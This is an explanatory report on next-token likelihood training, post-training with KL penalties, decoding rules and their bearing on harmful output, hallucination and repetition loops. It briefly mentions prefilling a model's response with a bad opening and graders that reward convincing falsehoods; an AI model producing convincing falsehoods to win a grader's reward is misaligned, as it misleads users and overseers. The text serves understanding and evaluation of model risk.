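# Next-token likelihood training, decoding rules and the safety of language models

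## How a language model is trained and how text is drawn from it

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a text, such as the first half of a sentence, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A second, much simpler program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most chatbots and coding assistants write their answers this way and cannot delete a piece once it is added.

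A language model learns its next-token probabilities from very large collections of text. This text includes abuse, fraud, private details and bad advice, so a model that fits it closely gives some probability to similar text. Developers then train the model further to make such text unlikely. How often it still appears depends partly on that further training and partly on the decoding rule, which selects each token using the model's probabilities. A developer can change this rule without changing the model.

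### From tokens to the probability of a text

The pieces are tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, though punctuation marks have tokens too, and so does the end of a text. The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. For a given opening, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Writing zᵢ for the logit of token i:

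pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. Because the exponential of any finite number is positive, the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Training can make a token extremely unlikely after a given opening, but ruling it out requires a further step outside the softmax.

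The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where the upright bar means "given". This is the autoregressive factorisation, and a model that generates text in the same order, left to right, is an autoregressive model. The equation itself involves no approximation, because any probability distribution over sequences factors like this. What a model approximates is each term on the right. The end-of-text token has a job here as well: as Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, point out, it lets the model spread its probability over texts of every possible length.

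*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) gave the standard reason for estimating next-word probabilities with a neural network instead of counting how often each word follows each context. A full table for runs of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, and almost all of those runs appear in no collection of text. The network represented each word as a short list of learned numbers, and words with similar uses ended up with similar numbers. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom therefore also raised the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room. The same mechanism makes today's models fluent, and it means that training on one text raises the probability of many others that nobody has written.

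### Training on the next token

Likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of the training text receive as high a probability as possible. In practice developers minimise the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39. The exponential of the loss, here exactly 4, is the model's perplexity on the text. This means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. On a million-word collection of English, Bengio and colleagues reached a test perplexity of 258, compared with 348 for a good method that counted three-word sequences.

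The formula uses one number per position, the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It has no term for whether the text is true, lawful or kind. An accurate sentence and a libel add the same amount to the loss if the model gave their tokens the same probabilities.

During this training, the model always predicts the next token from the real text. If the text is "The cat sat on the mat", the model may give "slept" a higher probability than "sat" after "The cat". The loss reflects the low probability of "sat", but the next prediction still starts from "The cat sat". This is called teacher forcing, which Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, credit to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. It follows directly from the factorisation, in which each term is conditional on the tokens that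 actually came before.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) contrasts training, where the model predicts each token from a stretch of the reference text, with generation, where it predicts from the user's prompt and the tokens it has already produced. The contexts in generation can come to differ from those in training, and small errors may then compound.

### Pretraining and post-training

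Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which is likelihood training on general text and gives the model most of its knowledge and general command of language. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a recent family of open models, describes pretraining on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers in several languages. The data include about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so the prefixes used in teacher forcing are no longer all human-written. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. Many developers now add a midtraining stage before later training, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that frontier models generally include one.

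Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the purpose of post-training as making a model follow instructions and avoid harmful outputs. Refusals, responses that decline a request, come mostly from this stage. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), developers then commonly use either preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

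Likelihood training continues into post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that took a small OLMo 2 model (an open model from the research institute AI2) through the later stages of training, lists the objective at each one. Midtraining and supervised fine-tuning both use cross-entropy, but in fine-tuning only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The model trains on text it has generated only in the final stages, which use reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. A penalty in those stages discourages the model's probabilities from moving too far from where they started.

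Post-training also tends to concentrate the probabilities. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one dominates. On continuing news articles, the entropy was 2.37 for the pretrained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.52 for its chat version. With less spread in the probabilities, the choice of decoding rule usually had less effect on the chat model's results, though it still had some.

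### Rules that look for likely text

A decoding rule is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step, but this does not always produce the most probable text overall.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most probable second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but the most probable text starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding misses this text because it chooses the first token without taking into account the probabilities of the second.

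Finding the most probable text by checking every candidate is impractical because, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the number of candidates is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens. Beam search is the usual compromise. It goes back to Harpy, a speech recogniser that Bruce Lowerre described in a 1976 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, explains that at each step Harpy discarded everything except "a beam of near-miss alternatives around the best path", which kept the search from growing exponentially.

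Sutskever and colleagues describe a version of beam search for neural models. The program keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width. It extends each one with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the token probabilities, and keeps the most probable results. Any text that reaches the end token moves to a list of finished candidates. In the example above, a beam of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, compares 0.30 with 0.36 after the second, and finds the text that starts with B. A beam of width 1 is the same as greedy decoding. Widening the beam has limited benefit, because the program still drops any text whose opening ranks below the cut, however well it would have continued. In Sutskever and colleagues' English-to-French translation tests, increasing the width from 1 to 2 raised the translation quality score from 33.0 to 34.5, and increasing it to 12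 added only another 0.3.

### Rules that draw at random

Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Without further adjustment, it produces each complete text with a probability equal to the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the text that starts with B would come up in 36% of runs.

Temperature adjusts the odds. It is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

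pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Values below 1 sharpen it towards the most probable tokens, and values above 1 flatten it. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so software commonly uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0. The standard reference for temperature is a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it can make the most probable text less likely to appear. In the two-token example, T = 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.69 and B 0.31. The most probable text starts with B, so it comes up in at most 31% of runs, down from 36%. A low temperature moves the output towards what greedy decoding would produce, which may not be the most probable text.

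Truncation is the step that can rule a token out. It sets the probability of the less likely tokens to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. The common truncation methods differ in where they set the cutoff.

Top-k sampling draws the next token from only the k most probable tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used it with k = 10 to write short stories, because sampling from the full vocabulary sometimes produced very unlikely words. A fixed k keeps the same number of tokens whether two or two hundred are plausible at a given point.

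*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which varies the number of candidate tokens at each step. The rule ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set, the nucleus, might hold a single token where the next word is obvious and, by the paper's estimate, up to about a thousand where it is not.

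Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least b × m, where m is the probability of the most probable token and b is a chosen base value. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Turning Up the Heat* with high temperatures in mind, and recommend a b between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, that falls to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, because it still keeps many poor candidates. Min-p removes everything except "light" and "sunlight", which raises the probability of "light" to 80.9%.

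The table applies each rule to an invented model with only five candidates to follow "The cat sat on the". The figures are percentages.

| Rule | mat | floor | sofa | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.4 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Temperature 2 | 34.8 | 24.6 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
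| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 51.5 | 25.8 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 0 |

Real systems often combine these rules, and then the order matters. The standard implementation of min-p that Nguyen and colleagues describe applies temperature before truncation. If a program applies a temperature of 2 to the table's first row and then a nucleus of 0.8, the top three tokens add up to only 78.5%, so the nucleus also includes "roof", which it excluded before the temperature change. Which tokens can appear therefore depends on the temperature as well as on p.

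Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026) write in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* that sampling directly from a model's raw probabilities is uncommon. They note that many popular models, including the GPT series, Gemini and Claude, apply methods such as top-k or top-p by default or offer them as an option.

### Where risk can enter

Training and text generation can contribute to harmful output in three ways. First, the likelihood objective rewards the model for matching its training text, wanted or not, so the model can still assign probability to a dangerous answer or a memorised passage. Second, the sampling rule governs how often that probability turns into output. In the table, the same model writes "moon" between 0% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the rule. Third, the model generates text from left to right, with each token depending on those before it, so a bad opening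 becomes context for everything that follows. That opening may come from an unlucky draw or from a prefill, which is text that someone else has placed at the start of the model's response.

An evaluator can separately examine the probabilities a model assigns, the decoding rule, and the opening of a response, whereas a single count of harmful replies at one setting combines their effects. The evaluator can compute the probability of a particular harmful text without sampling anything. Running the same prompts through the same model under several decoding rules isolates the effect of the rule, and fixing the first few tokens of a response shows how much the rest depends on them.

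## Working out what likelihood training leaves in a model

An evaluator can predict a good deal about a model from its training objective before sampling from it. The objective favours models that give some probability to everything in the training text. Post-training lowers the probability of unwanted text but does not bring it to zero. The objective also allows a model to give probability to text the data never contained, including false statements that resemble the true ones.

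### Why a model covers its training text

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the source of the training data, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The average cross-entropy loss over whole texts splits into two parts:

−Σₓ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The entropy of the source, H(p), does not depend on the model, so training can only reduce the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. Maximising likelihood is therefore the same as minimising this divergence, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. With the data first and the model second, the divergence is usually called forward KL.

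The order matters because forward KL penalises omissions more heavily than inventions. Suppose 1% of the training texts are abusive. One model matches the data everywhere else but gives abusive text a total probability of one in a million, so its divergence is 0.082. A second model covers all the data in the right proportions but puts 1% of its probability on texts that the source never produces. Its divergence is 0.010, about an eighth as much. If the first model's probability for abusive text fell towards zero, its divergence would grow without limit.

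Likelihood training pushes a model to assign probability to toxic, false and dangerous text, like any other text, roughly in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. The push is weak for very rare text because the expected loss weights each text x by its probability p(x) in the data. Developers can weaken it further by filtering the data, although a model that generalises may still give some probability to text similar to what they removed.

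The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text has some probability too. Kalai and Vempala point out that such a model must produce falsehoods with some positive probability, but that we learn little from this unless we know how large the probability is, because it may be tiny.

In an early study, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues measured how often pretrained models produce toxic text. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages, drew 25 continuations of each from the models, and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Even among openings the classifier rated non-toxic, 48% led GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, to at least one toxic continuation. The chance that a single continuation was toxic was much lower, since each opening had 25 chances to produce one. About 4% of the documents in GPT-2's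 training text also scored as toxic.

### Post-training changes the odds

Most accounts of post-training by reinforcement learning start from an objective with two parts. A reward r(x) scores each response, and a penalty discourages the new model π from moving away from the model it started from, here p_base:

J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π ‖ p_base)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that maximises this objective:

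p*(x) = p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective in terms of p* as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals p*. The paper describes the result as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, with the base model as the prior and the reward serving as the evidence.

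For any two responses a and b to the same prompt, Z cancels:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [p_base(a) / p_base(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

Any finite reward multiplies the base model's odds of a response by a positive number, so it cannot reduce them to zero. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that derives the same result, allows rewards as low as minus infinity, the only value that would reduce a response's probability to zero.

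Suppose a base model gives a harmful response to a dangerous request 70% of the time, and all harmful responses earn the same reward, 8β below the reward for a harmless one. Before normalising, the harmful share becomes 0.7 × exp(−8) = 0.000235. Dividing by 0.3 + 0.000235 gives 0.00078, so about one sample in 1,280 is now harmful.

The table shows how the result changes with the size of the reward gap, for that prompt and for one where the base model is harmful only 1% of the time.

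| Reward gap | Harmful probability, starting from 70% | Harmful probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1% |
| 2β | 24% | 1 in 730 |
| 4β | 4.1% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 8β | 1 in 1,280 | 1 in 295,000 |
| 12β | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 16 million |

The same training thus leaves very different amounts of risk on different prompts, depending on how likely pretraining made harmful responses to each one. Responses with equal rewards also keep the relative odds they had in the base model, so when the trained model gives a harmful response, it will tend to be the sort the base model would have given.

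If every continuation of a bad opening earns the same low reward, the factor exp(r/β) in the formula is the same for all of them and cancels. After that opening, the optimal model therefore continues exactly as the base model would.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula describes the best possible distribution under a particular objective, and a real training run may stop well short of it. In the example above, moving from the base model to the optimum improves the objective by 4.4β. A model whose harmful probability is ten times the optimal value, 0.8% instead of 0.08%, loses only 0.011β of that improvement. A training run could therefore achieve more than 99.7% of the available improvement and still leave ten times as much harmful output as the formula predicts. The objective is almost flat in the region that matters to a safety evaluator, so training could also easily push the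 probability below the predicted value.

The penalty may also matter less in practice than in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. These penalties let training gain more of the measured reward for the same distance, but no more of the true reward that the measure was supposed to track. Without any penalty, however, the optimal solution puts all its probability on a single highest-reward response, which *SuperHF* (2023) calls distributional collapse.

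A harmful response that the scoring system wrongly rates as good becomes no less likely, and may become more likely. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, but developers train on a finite set of prompts and rely on the model to generalise to the rest. The formula does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which still uses the likelihood objective and so has no reward gap.

After all this, only the direction of the prediction still holds, which is that post-training should make unwanted text rare but not eliminate it. Later results on the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings fit that. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave the share of toxic continuations as 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4, both post-trained models. These figures are not directly comparable with the 48% for GPT-2, which was the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

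### False statements, copied and invented

Some of a model's false statements come from its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA* (2021) to measure these, with 817 questions on subjects where many people hold a mistaken belief, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect from minimizing forward KL, because a model that better fits text repeating a myth is more likely to repeat the myth itself.

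Post-training helps a lot with errors of this kind. According to the GPT-4 technical report, the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA*, but much better after post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise list common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. Their main result concerns a different source of hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods. This source would remain even if every sentence in the training data were true.

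The argument connects writing valid text to recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Then set up a classification test. Half of the items are valid texts, drawn in the same way as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the classifier: label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

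err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its misclassification rate on this "is it valid?" test. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training source that does.

The proof covers the two ways of failing the test. The first is an error above the threshold. Each such error counts for 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The second is a valid text below the threshold. If such texts make up a large share of the data, the model must also put a similar share of its output below the threshold, to within δ. Valid texts can account for very little of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must account for the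 rest.

An unknown birthday illustrates the inequality. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. Each probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error and misclassifies the valid half of the test. Here err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the true error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

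Some facts, such as spellings and simple arithmetic, follow a pattern, so a model can recognise a valid statement about them without having seen it before. It can't do this for birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model may also make errors because it represents something poorly, as when it has to count the letters in a word but receives the input as tokens.

### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, an evaluator can estimate the bound from the training data. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

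The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimate of how much of a population a sample has missed. If one in five mentions of a birthday in the training data is the only mention of that person's birthday, then about one in five new mentions will be for people whose birthdays aren't in the data. A model that states birthdays as often as they appear in its training data will have to guess these, and nearly every guess at a birthday is wrong.

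The full theorem is more careful than the 20% example. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% before subtracting δ. With a hundred million examples it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so for large datasets no general argument could raise the bound much further.

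The result depends on two conditions. The first is that the facts are arbitrary. In the formal model, each correct answer is drawn at random, independently of the others, so an answer missing from the data can't be inferred from the rest. The second is that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies in the data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work in *Nature*, requires only a weak form of calibration. Its δ compares probabilities with frequencies at a single threshold, so a model that gave every text the same probability would pass.

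Likelihood training tends to produce this weak calibration. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by some constant, and renormalising, would reduce the cross-entropy loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore have a δ near zero once training has reached a minimum. Measurements on GPT-4 agree with this, at least for multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

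Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis covers any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, not only next-token prediction. Left-to-right generation can add further errors, for instance when one mistake leads to another, but the same bound would apply to a model that wrote its whole answer at once.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts appearing once went from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Calibration also got worse, which helps explain why the slope was nearer to a half than to one.

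They then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings they tried. They also fine-tuned transformer models on short biographies, and fewer one-off facts again meant fewer false statements. However, a developer who uses this method risks more memorisation, because repeated text is the text a model is most likely to memorise word for word.

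The singleton account fits references to books and articles less well. Kalai and Vempala observe that publications usually appear in many places, such as CVs and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them, but models have been notorious for doing so. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, arguing that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is plausible, and it means a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate.

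### What abstaining can and cannot fix

A model that always responds "I don't know" never makes a false statement, which the bound permits because the model is badly calibrated. If the training data answer a kind of question 90% of the time and the model never does, δ is 0.9 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Adding examples of abstention to the pretraining data is not enough by itself to prevent false statements, because the theorem already allows for such examples. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as its data do, rather than specifically when it doesn't know the answer.

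Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a fixed database of questions and a calculator, which abstains on everything else. Post-training can move a language model towards this behaviour, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated. The extent of the change varies widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species of microbe, with "NA" as an allowed answer. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. All 57 models shared the likelihood objective, so it cannot explain such a wide range.

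Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists partly because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

The 2026 paper shows how the choice of score affects a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so anyone choosing a model by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard. But with one point off for each error, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of the total.

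Critics have questioned both Kalai and colleagues' diagnosis of hallucination and their remedy. A 2026 forum post, *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, based only on the paper's abstract and introduction, suggests that the link to classification may be trivial and questions whether random facts are the main cause of hallucination. The link does have a short proof and predicts little by itself, but the singleton result makes a prediction that the film-record experiment supports. The post also says that graders used in post-training may reward convincing falsehoods. This seems to me the better objection, and Kalai and colleagues address it only in a note that language-model graders may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct.

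The same post repeated one of the 2025 paper's examples, a request for Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered that they did not know, while DeepSeek's default model made up a date three times in a row. The DeepSeek model answered that it did not know when explicitly given that option. These results suggest that hallucination is avoidable in finished products, which the theorem does not rule out.

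Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that the proposed remedy, confidence thresholds, would reduce hallucinations but make chatbots worse to use. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. Kalai and colleagues would let the threshold vary with the stakes, but they concede that real users rarely state one. An evaluator should record both abstentions and errors, since a model can reduce its errors by abstaining more often and its abstentions by guessing.

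### Saying new things without saying false ones

Giving up calibration does not prevent hallucination if the model still makes new statements. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Every training statement in their setting is true, so hallucinating always involves innovating. They also show that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. Collecting more data does not eliminate this as long as the model keeps innovating.

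The proof assumes that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the data. It depends mostly on the second assumption, which fits birthdays well but arithmetic very badly, because a model can learn the rules of addition and apply them to sums it has never seen.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. Some mathematical arguments show that any computable system must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Taking this as given, the paper proves that a suitable algorithm and enough good data can make the probability of meeting such an input negligible. It does not show that anyone could collect the data. An evaluator can reconcile the two results by asking whether the facts in question follow a learnable pattern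 and how often the training data cover them.

A model that is too cautious about new statements can also leave out valid ones. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a learner that sees more and more valid examples from an unknown, infinite set. In the limit, a consistent learner produces only valid new examples, and a learner with breadth can produce all of them. A lack of consistency is hallucination, and a lack of breadth is mode collapse, where the output covers only part of what is valid.

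Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that consistency alone is achievable for any countable list of candidate sets. Kalavasis and colleagues later proved that, for most such lists and a large class of generators that includes next-token predictors, consistency and breadth cannot be achieved together. The theorem concerns which texts a model can produce at all, not how often it produces them. Under its definitions, a model sampling from a full softmax always has breadth and is never consistent, because it can produce every text. The trade-off becomes a practical constraint for generators that cannot produce some texts, such as models with truncated sampling.

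The impossibility disappears if the learner also sees labelled examples of invalid output. Likelihood training on ordinary text provides no such examples, but post-training does, through rejected responses and low rewards. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that this feedback may be what allows a model to hallucinate less without losing much variety. It is less clear whether current methods achieve this. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a position paper, argues that post-training on human preferences can worsen some forms of miscalibration, though it acknowledges that such training has large safety benefits. The paper leaves the relationship between alignment training, calibration and variety as an open empirical question.

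## Choosing a decoding rule and recognising how it fails

Decoding rules that favour the most probable text can repeat a phrase endlessly or stop too soon. Rules that draw from many tokens will eventually pick one that makes no sense. Both problems also affect safety tests, because a harm classifier may count a loop or an empty reply as safe. Evaluators should therefore count broken replies separately from harmless ones.

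Holtzman and colleagues measured both problems on GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web pages and used each rule to generate passages of up to 200 tokens. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

| Rule | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
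|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

People write text that is much less predictable than the output of greedy or beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, searching for the most probable text is the wrong way to generate open-ended writing, however good the model is.

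### Repetition loops

Each time a model repeats a phrase, the phrase becomes more probable. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found the same effect in every model they tested, up to 65 billion parameters, even with strings of random tokens. They trace the effect to likelihood training on text that itself contains repetition. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model that fits such text learns this pattern and then applies it to its own output.

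Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repetition has a stronger effect on sentences that were more probable to begin with, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences. Once every token of the repeated phrase ranks first, greedy decoding continues the loop, whereas sampling can still leave it. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a 99% probability, sampling departs from the phrase in about 10% of repetitions. At 99.9% per token, this falls to about 1%, so even sampling can get stuck if a loop has run for long enough. A long loop may also end with the model outputting memorised training text.

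Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the likelihood objective. In greedy continuations from their model, 43% of short token sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They pointed out that likelihood training adjusts the whole distribution and pays little attention to which token ranks first, while greedy decoding uses nothing else. Their remedy adds a second term to the loss at each position:

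−α Σ_c log(1 − p(c | context))

Here c runs over the tokens already in the context, except the correct next one, and α sets the weight. With α = 1, a wrong repeat with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 0.01. In another version, the model writes its own continuations and the loss penalises repeated sequences in them. Training this version took fewer than 1,500 updates. In human evaluations, the retrained model with beam search did better than an ordinary model with nucleus sampling.

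The experiment shows that training can reduce loops, but it is weaker evidence about their cause, because penalising repetition should reduce it whatever the cause. Ordinary post-training also helps. Shi and colleagues found far fewer repeats in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the base version, even with greedy decoding, and suggested that cleaner training data may be the reason.

### Loops in reasoning models

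Loops have become common again in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from a US high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, 76% of responses looped in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 37% in a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. Another small model, trained on the outputs of a larger one, looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop as often as the original, so the difference suggests imperfect learning is a major cause of looping.

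Suppose, for example, that at some point in the training examples the writer takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If a model cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, likelihood training spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Going back to the start keeps its 30%, so it is the most probable choice, and greedy decoding takes it every time.

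Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a path-finding task. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. They then added wrong turns to the training examples so the model also learned to explore. At a temperature of 1, this model succeeded about 72% of the time, but its responses averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because it got the model out of loops without correcting the probabilities that caused them.

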